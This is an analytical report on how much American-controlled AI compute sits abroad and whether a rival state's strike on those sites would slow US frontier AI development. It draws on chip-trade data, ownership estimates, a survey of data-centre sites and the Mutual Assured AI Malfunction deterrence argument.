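# Would destroying foreign-hosted compute slow American frontier AI?

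## What is foreign-hosted compute, and why might a rival attack it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies depend on large numbers of specialised chips and on the data centres that house and power them. The industry calls this processing capacity *compute*. American companies control most of the world's AI compute, and some of what they control is in other countries. That part is *foreign-hosted compute*, and the country where it is located is the *host state*.

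In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East, and what a hostile state could achieve by destroying such sites became a practical question. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, opens with this attack. American writers usually have China in mind as the rival, and they fear that the United States will lose its lead in *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given date and the work of developing them.

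### What compute does and how to count it

AI developers use compute for training and inference. *Training* means producing or improving a model, and at the frontier it occupies many thousands of chips at once. *Inference* means running a finished model. Developers use inference to answer customers and for much of their own research, since researchers have to run models to test them.

Companies have a reason to run inference near their users, because customers waiting for an answer notice delay. Training is much less tied to location. For Brookings, the distinction that matters for strategy is between facilities that develop frontier models and facilities that serve them. It counts inference for research as development, so a foreign site that does no training may still matter to the frontier. How the world's compute divides between training and inference is uncertain. Brookings cites the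 International Energy Agency's view that energy use has shifted decisively to inference, but also a joint study by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI that found the trend unclear.

*Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, gives three reasons for a state to care who has more compute. The country with the strongest compute can train the most advanced systems, improve and deploy them at scale, and run the experiments that lead to better methods. Better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given level of capability about every eight months, by the estimate CNAS uses. But frontier systems keep using more compute, so efficiency gains have not removed the need to build more.

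Chips vary so much in speed that their number alone is a poor measure of computing power. In *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI hardware, converts chip counts into *H100-equivalents*, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures rated speed, which is higher than the speed developers get in practice. Epoch AI also estimates ownership mainly from chip vendors' revenue, and a delivered chip can wait weeks or months before it runs.

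Companies tend to announce data centres in megawatts of electrical power instead, but the amount of compute per megawatt varies. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that a site under construction in Abu Dhabi will have 253,000 H100-equivalents at 200 megawatts in December 2026 and about 2 million at 1,000 megawatts in early 2028. Compute would grow about eightfold while power grows fivefold, presumably because the later buildings will hold newer chips.

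Most of this hardware belongs to the *hyperscalers*, the very large cloud companies. In the ownership data, this group is Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, although Meta runs its data centres for its own use and has no cloud business. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the five together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Cloud companies organise their data centres into *regions*. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, a region has at least three *availability zones*, all within 100 kilometres of each other. Each zone has one or more data centres and its own power and cooling, so that one accident does not stop the whole region. AWS's *Availability Zones* lists the shared failures that this design should prevent: faults in power, water or fibre, and earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods. The list does not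 include war, which can affect every zone in a region.

According to AWS's *Regions and Availability Zones*, 30 of the company's 39 regions lie outside North America. That does not mean most of its AI compute is abroad, because a region can run websites and databases with few AI chips or none. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a census of public cloud facilities in which a few countries host most of the advanced AI compute, while many other places have modest equipment suited to inference, or nothing.

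### Location, ownership, rental and use

It is easy to confuse the country where a chip is located, the company that owns it, the company that rents it, and the company whose models run on it. At Narvik, in the Norwegian Arctic, one company owns the chips, another rents them, and a third company's models run on them.

In *Introducing Stargate Norway*, the American AI developer OpenAI announced plans for a 230-megawatt data center in Norway. The British cloud company Nscale would design and build it, a joint venture between Nscale and the Norwegian group Aker would own it, and OpenAI would be one of the first customers. OpenAI and Nscale then failed to agree on terms. In April 2026, Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 more Nvidia chips from Nscale at the site, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI still expects to use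 the site and plans to obtain the compute through its existing $250 billion cloud contract with Microsoft, Quartz (2026) reported. Under this plan, an American laboratory would rent from an American cloud company, which rents from a British one, in a building that a Norwegian firm was to own in part.

| Question | Answer at Narvik | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the chip stand? | Norway | Whose law applies, and whose territory an attacker would violate |
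| Who owns the site? | Nscale and Aker, under the original plan | Who bears the loss and decides whether to rebuild |
| Who rents the capacity? | Microsoft | Who must find other capacity for its customers |
| Whose models will run there? | OpenAI's | Whose work stops |

Confusing these questions leads to wrong totals. Epoch AI tracks ownership, so it assigns rented compute to the cloud company that provides it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American laboratories, own almost none of the compute they use, so they hardly appear in its data, although they use a large part of the hyperscalers' hardware. The data also omit location. A chip counted as American may be in Virginia or Malaysia, and a chip that an American company rents from a foreign owner is not counted as American.

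Epoch AI judges that G42, an Emirati technology company, probably owns the chips at the Abu Dhabi site and that OpenAI will use them. Gulf News' *Stargate UAE* quotes the Abu Dhabi authorities as saying that G42 will build the cluster and that OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. The compute is Emirati by ownership, but an attack on it would take capacity from an American developer. The term *US-controlled compute* therefore covers all compute that American companies own or lease long-term, wherever it is located.

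When an American company leases a data centre abroad, neither the company nor the host state has full control over it. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* points out that control also depends on ownership and supply chains, and that judging by location alone can overestimate a country's control. The host government may still have legal powers to demand data or alter operations, and Brookings warns that a host could use American dependence on its sites as leverage in a dispute.

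### Why a rival might choose such a target

The best-known argument that states will attack each other's AI projects is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper considers a state that is close to building superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If that state keeps control of the system, it may gain a "strategic monopoly", a dominance that even its rivals' nuclear weapons could not check. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. Either outcome threatens a rival's survival, so the rival has reason to disable the project before it succeeds. The United States reasoned similarly in the early 1960s, when it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

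The paper also argues that sabotage is far easier than protection. Burying a large data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and would still leave it exposed to insiders and hackers. Any state that races for dominance must therefore expect its rivals to stop it, and may decide not to race. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

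MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction less than its name suggests. Mutual assured destruction relies on a threat to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM relies on a threat to act first, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone and whose danger the two sides may judge very differently. Whether such a standoff would be stable is disputed, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists ambiguous stability and escalation among its drawbacks.

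Physical destruction also comes late in the paper's scheme, a ladder that begins with espionage and climbs through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and then to wider hostilities. The paper calls physical strikes "likely unnecessary" because the lower rungs should be enough. It recommends that rivals spare data centres that only run consumer services. It also advises states to build large sites far from cities so that an attack would not endanger the population.

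A rival might see a foreign site as an easier and less risky place to carry out the threat that MAIM describes. A strike on American soil is an attack on the homeland of a nuclear power, whereas a strike in a host country might destroy the same chips and kill few or no Americans. The attacker might hope that Washington would treat this as a less serious attack. The host may also be weaker than the United States and less able to retaliate. Brookings observes that sites in unstable regions face risks that American authorities may be unable to control, and that no agreement with a host government can guarantee their physical safety.

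Attacking American compute abroad may only seem less risky than attacking it in the United States. The attacker would wrong both the host country and the United States, and some hosts have powerful allies, such as Norway, which belongs to NATO. Brookings also foresees that the United States could make new security commitments to defend large training clusters abroad, which would further increase the risk to an attacker.

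A rival's motive for attack may not apply to foreign-hosted data centres. Under MAIM, a state has a reason to stop a project that is about to dominate it. A data centre that answers customers' questions is not such a project, and destroying it would not interrupt a training run in Texas. CNAS recommends that the United States keep frontier training at home and in its closest allies, and offer other partners compute below the frontier. If companies follow that pattern, the sites that are easiest to attack will hold the work that matters least to the race. However, many AI chips can do both training and inference, so a rival may judge a site by what it could be used for next year. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect a nation's power to depend on how many chips it can run its AI systems on, as well as on how capable those systems are.

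### Three meanings of "slow"

Whether such an attack would slow American AI depends on what "slow" means, and the word has at least three senses here.

The mildest effect of an attack is *interrupted service*. Customers lose access to a model or a cloud product until the company repairs the site or moves the work. This can be costly and very visible without slowing frontier development.

A *setback* is a loss of US-controlled compute, measured by how far it moves the total back along its growth path. Suppose the stock grows by a factor *g* each year and an attack destroys a fraction *f* of it. The stock then stands where it stood *s* months earlier, with

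*s* = 12 × ln(1 / (1 − *f*)) / ln *g*.

If a stock of compute doubles every year, losing a tenth sets it back about 1.8 months, and losing half sets it back twelve months. Faster growth shortens the setback, so if the stock quadrupled every year, losing a tenth would set it back only about 0.9 months. A setback in compute may not delay models by the same amount, because a company that has lost chips can choose what to give up, and it may cut service to customers to keep a training run going.

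*Relative gain* is the change in the time gap between the United States and the rival, after losses on both sides. Analysts often measure that gap in months between the releases of comparable models. For example, CNAS notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed roughly as well as OpenAI's o1, a little more than four months after o1. If an attack delays American developers by three months and the American response delays the rival by two, the rival gains one month. If the response instead delays the rival by four months, the rival falls one month further behind.

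For a rival in a race, the third sense matters most, because a shared delay brings the rival no closer to the lead. The one exception, which comes from MAIM itself, is a state whose main fear is that someone will lose control of a superintelligence. That state might welcome a setback for everybody, including its own developers.

The size of these effects depends on four factors. The first is the share of US-controlled compute located abroad, which limits how much an attacker could destroy there. The second is substitutability, the extent to which other sites can take over the lost work. It determines how long service is interrupted and which work is displaced, though moving work elsewhere does not replace the lost chips. The third is replacement time, the time until new chips are running in new or repaired buildings, which determines how long the setback lasts. The fourth is how the United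 States, the host state and their allies react to the attack, which could cause the attacker a larger loss than the United States suffered.

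## How much American AI computing capacity is abroad?

Customs records show roughly which countries have received the world's AI chips, but not which companies control them. Data on chip ownership leave out location, so an estimate of foreign-hosted compute has to combine the two. Epoch AI publishes both datasets, but they cover different dates and rest on different evidence, so the result is a fairly wide range.

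### Where the chips went

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, using customs records, that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries.

Customs records can support such an estimate because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, which joins the processor to its memory and casing (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the release). A chip bound for any other country then has to cross at least one border, where customs offices normally record the type of goods, their value and the trading partner. In principle, subtracting what a country ships onward from what it imports gives the amount that stayed. Chips that never cross a border, such as those Huawei makes and sells in China, leave no customs record, so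 Epoch AI adds data on domestic production.

Customs forms do not state computing power, so an estimate of this kind also has to infer which chips a shipment contained. That inference matters a great deal. China has received about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker models, as 何 reports. (It is a coincidence that all other countries together also have about 18%, in their case of the computing power.)

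The United States received 60% to 63% of new AI compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025, and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's figures. So the share of compute outside the United States has been falling, even though American companies have announced large campuses abroad. The amount outside the United States has still grown, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

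### Errors in the customs data

Servers may pass through several countries before they are used, and an estimate can place them in the wrong one if a country re-exports them without recording it. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An estimate based on the Malaysian records alone would place more than $3 billion of servers in Malaysia when they were in fact in China.

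Smuggling could therefore inflate the 18% that appears to be in other countries. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. That median is about 3% of the world's stock, which Epoch AI puts at about 20 million. If the customs estimate wrongly placed all the smuggled chips in these other countries, their true share would be closer to 15%, or 10% at the top of the smuggling range.

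The correction is probably smaller than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies at just over 5% of world compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Adding the median smuggling estimate gives 8% or 9%, close to the customs-based figure of 10%. This suggests the customs method already counts many of the smuggled chips, although the two datasets cover different periods and the match may be partly luck.

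Customs records also include chips that nobody has installed yet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that chips go into operation between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia records the sale, with a median of about one quarter. Even this short delay affects many chips because the stock is growing so fast. If the stock grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, the last three months' deliveries make up about a fifth of everything delivered so far.

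The installation delay should be somewhat shorter when measured from import than from sale, because Nvidia can record a sale when its chips reach a server assembler, and the finished server may enter its final country later. Still, the newest chips have gone mostly to the United States, so counting only running chips would probably lower the American share by a percentage point or two. Smuggling and installation delays shift the estimate in opposite directions, and neither shifts it enough to replace 72, 10 and 18 as a starting point.

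### The most that could be abroad

Suppose that American companies control all the compute in the United States, none in China, and a fraction *c* of the compute everywhere else. The foreign-hosted share of US-controlled compute is then

18*c* / (72 + 18*c*).

| Fraction of compute in other countries under American control | US-controlled compute, as a share of the world total | Part of US-controlled compute that is abroad |
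|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 20% |
| Three-quarters | 85.5% | 16% |
| Half | 81% | 11% |
| A quarter | 76.5% | 6% |

The ceiling is therefore about 20%. It could be slightly higher, because foreign companies own some of the chips in the United States, which reduces the American total. But even if they controlled five of the 72 points, the ceiling would rise only to 21%.

American companies cannot control all the compute in third countries, because governments, universities and local cloud companies have some there too. So do Chinese companies, and their share is large enough to estimate. Epoch AI notes that American export controls have restricted the chips that China can buy, but have generally allowed Chinese companies to rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. Its smuggling figures exclude this rented compute, so the two amounts do not overlap.

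ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* that about a fifth of China's compute supply in November 2026 was rented abroad. If the other four-fifths is the compute in China, which is 10% of the world total, Chinese companies rent about 2.5% of the world's compute in other countries. Subtracting this from the 18% leaves 15.5% and lowers the ceiling from 20% to about 18%.

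ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative and has already revised them. In April 2026 it put rented compute at more than a third of China's supply. If the share is a third instead of a fifth, the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad would be about 5% of the world's total, and the ceiling would be 15%.

American companies own some of the chips that Chinese companies rent. Oracle has a site in Indonesia that ChinaTalk links to Chinese tenants, and in early November 2026 it cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent. Oracle's chips are US-controlled whoever rents them, so subtracting all Chinese rentals slightly understates American capacity abroad. But the tenant matters more than the owner to an attacker, because destroying chips that Tencent was using would have cost Oracle money but taken capacity from a Chinese developer.

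The American part of this compute may soon grow. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that requires suppliers to have a licence to send chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to more compute than about 760 H100s provide. If the department enforces the rule, some of these data centres will have to find new tenants. American companies are likely candidates, so their foreign-hosted compute could increase without any new construction. ChinaTalk considers enforcement uncertain, and the rule exempts systems that only recommend content, an exemption that a generous reading could make very wide.

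### The least that could be abroad

Ownership data give a minimum for how much American compute is abroad. If American companies own a larger share of the world's compute than the United States contains, at least the difference must be in other countries.

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. That is one point less than the 72% located in the United States, so these figures alone don't show that any American-owned compute is abroad. But other American companies own chips too. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, used about 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and owned most of them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is about 3% of the world's stock, which raises the American share to about 74%. American-owned compute equal to at least 2% of the world's total must therefore be abroad, which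 is about 3% of what the American companies own.

This comparison mixes two dates. The ownership figure describes the end of 2025, while the 72% runs to June 2026 and includes six months in which an unusually large share of new chips went to the United States. If the stock grew 2.5 times a year, about 37% of all the compute supplied since 2022 arrived in those six months. The American share at the end of 2025 was then

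(72 − 0.37 × 78) / 0.63 ≈ 68%.

At that rate of growth, capacity added in 2025 made up 60% of the stock at the end of the year. Weighting the 2025 share at 60% and the earlier shares at 40% also gives about 68%.

In figures for the same date, American companies owned at least 74% of world compute and the United States contained 68%. American companies therefore had at least 6% of world compute abroad, or about 8% of what they owned. If they added nothing abroad in the first half of 2026, growth at home would have reduced that share to about 5% by June.

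The true figure is probably higher, because SpaceXAI and the hyperscalers are not the only American owners. About 21% of the world's compute remains after subtracting their shares and those of the Chinese companies. Smaller American cloud companies such as CoreWeave own part of this remainder, and the rest belongs to the many owners that Epoch AI lists as "Other". If American companies own five of these 21 percentage points, they own 79% of the world's compute in total, and 11 percentage points must be abroad.

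This is true even if the additional owners keep all their chips in the United States. Their chips would make up part of the 68% located there, so more of the hyperscalers' chips would have to be abroad. Eleven points would be about half of the compute that was outside both the United States and China at the end of 2025. The table's "half" row is therefore a reasonable central case, although the five points behind it are an assumption.

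The floor is much less certain than the ceiling because it is a small difference between two large estimates, so a modest error in either can remove most of it. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own chips, called TPUs, provide almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Across that interval, the hyperscalers' share of world compute ranges from about 70% to 72%. The estimates of the hyperscalers' Nvidia chips are also uncertain.

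Leases cause an error in the other direction, because the ownership data do not count the chips that American companies rent as theirs. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some of its compute from smaller cloud companies and then rents it out again. Where those companies are foreign, as at Narvik, the floor is too low.

### Other ways to count

Before the customs estimate appeared, the usual figure for the American share was about 75%. It comes from a list of known AI clusters (large groups of connected chips) compiled for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). According to Epoch AI, the rest of the listed performance as of May 2025 was in China, with 15%, and other countries, with about 10%. In the customs data, other countries had 18%. If American companies controlled all of the 10% in other countries, about 12% of their compute would be abroad.

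The difference between 10% and 18% probably comes from what each method can detect. A list of clusters includes systems large or public enough for researchers to find, while customs records also cover the few hundred chips that a bank or a university buys. If compute outside the two leading countries tends to be in smaller installations, a list of clusters will miss more of it. Such a list is therefore a better guide to sites where someone could train a large model than to total capacity.

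The two methods also disagree about China, whose share is 15% in the list but 10% in the customs data. This difference is harder to explain, because the list would be expected to understate China's share. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same data up to July 2025, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

The difference in units may be part of the reason. The cluster list measures 16-bit operations, while H100-equivalents compare chips by their 8-bit rate. For chips without an 8-bit mode, the H100-equivalent count uses the 16-bit rate, but the H100 is about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so a country with many such chips has a larger share on the 16-bit measure. China's share has also declined over time, so it should be larger in a list from 2025 than in a total that includes 2026.

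Figures for general cloud capacity are much less useful here. About three-quarters of Amazon's cloud regions are outside North America, which is nearly four times the highest share of AI compute that could be abroad. Many businesses must keep their data in their own country, and a local region with ordinary servers is enough for that.

Amazon, by contrast, had about half of its Trainium2 AI chips at one campus in Indiana. Epoch AI estimates in its documentation that the campus had about 700,000 of them at the end of 2025, and Amazon said in early 2026 that it had deployed 1.4 million in total. The campus had more than 2% of the world's AI compute.

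Counting buildings has the same weakness. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. In such a count, the Indiana campus and a small building full of web servers each count as one data centre.

### Frontier developers and the kind of work

The national totals cover all AI compute, and frontier developers use only part of it. Epoch AI estimates what the five largest American developers used at the end of 2025:

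| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median estimate) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |

Together, the frontier developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly 40% of the compute that American companies owned. The rest ranks posts and advertisements, runs AI features in other products, or serves the cloud companies' many other customers. American companies could therefore have 10% or even 20% of their compute abroad while the frontier developers used almost none there.

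The evidence on Anthropic suggests that frontier work is more concentrated in the United States than American AI computing is on average. Amazon's Indiana campus had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, or about 40% of all the compute Anthropic used, and Anthropic is almost certainly its only user or nearly so. A second Amazon site, in Mississippi, had about 200,000 more. Anthropic probably uses that site too, though the evidence is thinner. If it does, more than half of its compute was at these two sites. SpaceXAI's largest data centre is also in the United States, in Tennessee. But these are only two of the five developers, and the rest of their compute could still be abroad.

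Epoch AI's datasets do not show how foreign-hosted compute divides between training and inference. Customs records cannot show what a chip does after it arrives, and the data on developers leave out location. Somewhat more is known about how developers divide their compute overall. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and about half for serving users. In 2024, the share for research and training was larger. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training.

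Half of OpenAI's compute serves users, so the company could put a large amount of capacity in other countries without moving any research or training there. It could also serve users, do research and train models at every site. These proportions and the national totals are consistent with both arrangements.

### A range for the foreign share

In mid-2026, American companies probably had between 5% and 18% of their AI compute abroad, most likely about 11%. The share would be 5% if they owned little beyond what the hyperscalers and SpaceXAI hold and added nothing abroad in the first half of the year. It would be 18% if they controlled all the compute outside the United States and China except what Chinese companies rent, and about 11% if they controlled half of the compute in those countries.

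The range has perhaps an 80% chance of containing the true share. That figure is a judgement, because the two datasets have no common error model from which to calculate an interval. The upper end is more certain than the range as a whole, because it depends mainly on where the chips went and much less on who owns them. The share could be above 25% only if the customs data contained a large error.

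Even a small share abroad is a lot of hardware. If the world's stock grew from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 32 million by June 2026, the central estimate is nearly 3 million H100-equivalents abroad, with a range of about 1.2 million to 5 million. By comparison, OpenAI, the largest user among the frontier developers, had about 1.7 million for all its work at the end of 2025.

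## What do the foreign sites do, and what is being built?

Public evidence ties only a small part of the nearly 3 million H100-equivalents abroad to particular buildings. Most of the foreign sites researchers have identified are much smaller than the main American ones, and two of the best known had no capacity running in late 2026.

### The main American sites

The largest AI data centre on record is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which SpaceXAI owns. Epoch AI estimates the size of such sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its estimates for November 2026 put these sites at the top:

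| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Pryor (North), Oklahoma | Google | – | 637,000 |

The Google figure comes from a slightly earlier edition of Epoch AI's data. IT power is the capacity available to the computing hardware, and cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50%. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of the power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

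OpenAI uses Abilene and Anthropic uses New Carlisle. Anthropic also uses Colossus 1, an older site owned by its competitor SpaceXAI, according to Epoch AI's list of record-setting data centres.

The leading laboratories probably do most of their largest training runs at sites like these, but the evidence is indirect. Large runs work best when the chips are close together, which favours the biggest campuses. Meta's intentions are clearer than most. Prometheus began as a conventional data centre in 2017, and Meta converted it for frontier AI work in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). But one campus can run many jobs at once, so its size does not show how much of it is training a model at a given time.

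### The main foreign sites

The table shows the status of five foreign sites or projects in late November 2026. "Announced only" means there is no clear public evidence of construction.

| Site | Operating | Under construction | Announced only | Chip owner and user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | None confirmed | 200 MW | 800 MW, then 4,000 MW on the wider campus | Probably G42; OpenAI |
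| Narvik, Norway | None confirmed | 92 MW | Up to 520 MW in total, under the original plan | Probably Nscale; Microsoft |
| Øvrebø, Norway | 42 MW | None known | None known | CoreWeave; possibly OpenAI |
| Stargate UK | None for OpenAI | Paused | Paused | Nscale; Google may rent the space |
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | 473 MW | None known | None known | Unknown |

The table leaves out Saudi Arabia, India and Japan, where American companies also have data centre plans, so its totals are a minimum.

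Stargate UAE is the largest of these projects with a known American user. It is the first gigawatt of the UAE-US AI Campus, a planned data centre site near Abu Dhabi of up to 5 GW. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) points out that the two are easy to confuse.

The first 200 MW were due before the end of 2026. By August the two buildings were enclosed and workers were installing equipment inside, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). The UAE's ambassador to Washington had said in May the first AI chips were already in the country, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). But both accounts come from people with an interest in the project. Epoch AI still listed no operating capacity at the site on 23 November, and its latest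 satellite image was a year old.

The next 800 MW are less certain. The image from November 2025 showed no clear sign of further buildings. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt in January 2028, assuming that work on eight more buildings began soon after that image was taken. The remaining 4 GW are only planned, and Emirati officials have been revising the plan since the Iran war. They now favour a network of sites across the country, some perhaps underground, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

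Export licences also limit the pace, so faster construction alone would not bring all of Stargate UAE into use much sooner. Epoch AI reports that G42, Oracle or both can apparently buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year for the UAE. If those were B300s, each equal to about 2.5 H100s, a year's allowance would provide roughly the 253,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects in the first two buildings. The rest of the site would need another 1.77 million. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips are each equal to about 8.8 H100s, if the 30,000 that Microsoft is renting at Narvik make up Epoch AI's estimate for that site. The rest of Stargate UAE would then need about 200,000 Rubin chips, or two more years' allowance.

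The partners at Narvik first announced 230 MW and 100,000 Rubin chips by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) now projects only 92 MW by then, and ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* reports that Microsoft's rental of 30,000 chips begins in 2027. The site's ownership changed in March 2026, when Nscale absorbed its joint venture with Aker and Aker became Nscale's largest shareholder.

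OpenAI paused its British project in April 2026 and blamed energy prices and regulation. It had planned to rent chips there from Nscale, and Google may take the space instead, ITPro reports. If Google does, the compute will still be under American control, but Google, not OpenAI, will depend on it.

The largest operating site in the table, Nusajaya in the Malaysian state of Johor, may not be American. DayOne runs the campus, but the owner of the chips is unknown. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates the site's capacity at 584,000 H100-equivalents. About half of that depends on Epoch AI's assumption that four buildings, which were unfinished in April, were running by October.

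Data centres in Johor have both American and Chinese customers. Microsoft and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, are spending billions of dollars on data centres there, according to *Malaysia’s Data Center Boom*. *How Malaysia Became Southeast Asia’s “Computing Power Hub”* (Zhang 2026) describes Johor as a key hub for Chinese companies' computing abroad. An attacker who destroyed Nusajaya without knowing its tenants might destroy Chinese capacity.

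Only Øvrebø, with 51,000 H100-equivalents, is both operating and clearly American-owned, according to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* (2026). That is less than 2% of the compute American companies probably have abroad, or about 4% if the true total is at the bottom of the range, 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026 (*AI data centers*). The database concentrates on sites that will reach roughly 100 MW, with a lower threshold outside the United States. Most of the missing compute is probably in ordinary cloud facilities too small to attract attention. If the rest of the foreign compute is spread across many small sites, an attack on any one of them would destroy very little of it.

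### Why foreign sites lean towards inference

Shorter delays for nearby users and data residency rules are both reasons to run inference abroad. Data residency rules are laws or contracts that require an organisation to keep its data in a particular country. A ministry or bank under such a rule cannot send confidential records to a model in Indiana, so the developer has to run the model in the customer's required country. The rules seldom affect where the developer trains the model, since it can copy the finished model to any site with suitable chips.

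The stated purposes of Stargate UAE fit this pattern. According to Reuters, Oracle chairman Larry Ellison said the finished site could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. The ambassador expects that the infrastructure in Abu Dhabi could serve about half the world's population. OpenAI is also building up local demand. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, November 2026) reported agreements to use OpenAI's systems in energy companies and the public sector.

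A company can still train models abroad. Training does not need to be near users, so a developer can choose a site for its cheap land and power. Fortune (2025) argues that this lets Malaysia compete for training work from distant customers. Narvik also has cheap power, with hydropower at 4 to 5 cents a unit, compared with up to 10 cents elsewhere in Europe.

Some foreign sites are also large enough for serious training. The first phase of Stargate UAE, with 253,000 H100-equivalents, would have been close in size to the world's largest site in mid-2025, New Carlisle, which had about 300,000. But the compute of the largest site has doubled about every seven months, and Stargate UAE's first phase now has only 17% of the compute of Colossus 2. If that growth continues, the finished Abu Dhabi site will open in early 2028 with about a third of the compute of the largest site at that time. It could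 train a capable model, but it would be an odd choice for a company's largest run.

No American laboratory appears to have said that it trained a frontier model at any of the foreign sites in the table, and Epoch AI's entries for them include no such run. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because companies rarely say where they trained a model, even at home. They also don't usually publish how a site's chips are divided between training, research and customers, and tenants and lease terms are often secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes public information on data centres as often incomplete or opaque. Satellite images can show how many cooling units are on a roof, but not what the chips are computing.

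The best judgement is therefore that the known foreign sites mainly run models or will run them, and that some may also do research.

### What pushes projects out of the United States

Electricity is the main constraint on new American data centres. Projects with a combined capacity of about 2,300 GW are waiting for US grid connections, according to The National, and a large AI campus can wait years for power. But many of these projects will never be built. GlobeSt describes "phantom data centers", whose developers request electricity without firm plans to build.

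Texas shows both the pressure on the grid and the exaggeration in requests to join it. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to join the state's main grid and stopped new approvals until the audit is complete. The grid's operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), had more than 1,800 projects in its queue. It had requests for 474 GW, about 90% of them from data centres, while the highest demand the grid has ever met is 91 GW (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*).

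The pause exempts data centres that generate their own power and those already under construction with approval to connect to the grid, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). It also may not apply in the about 50 Texas counties outside the ERCOT grid, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). A delay of a few months would matter little to a campus that opens in 2029, but the audit could lead to permanent restrictions.

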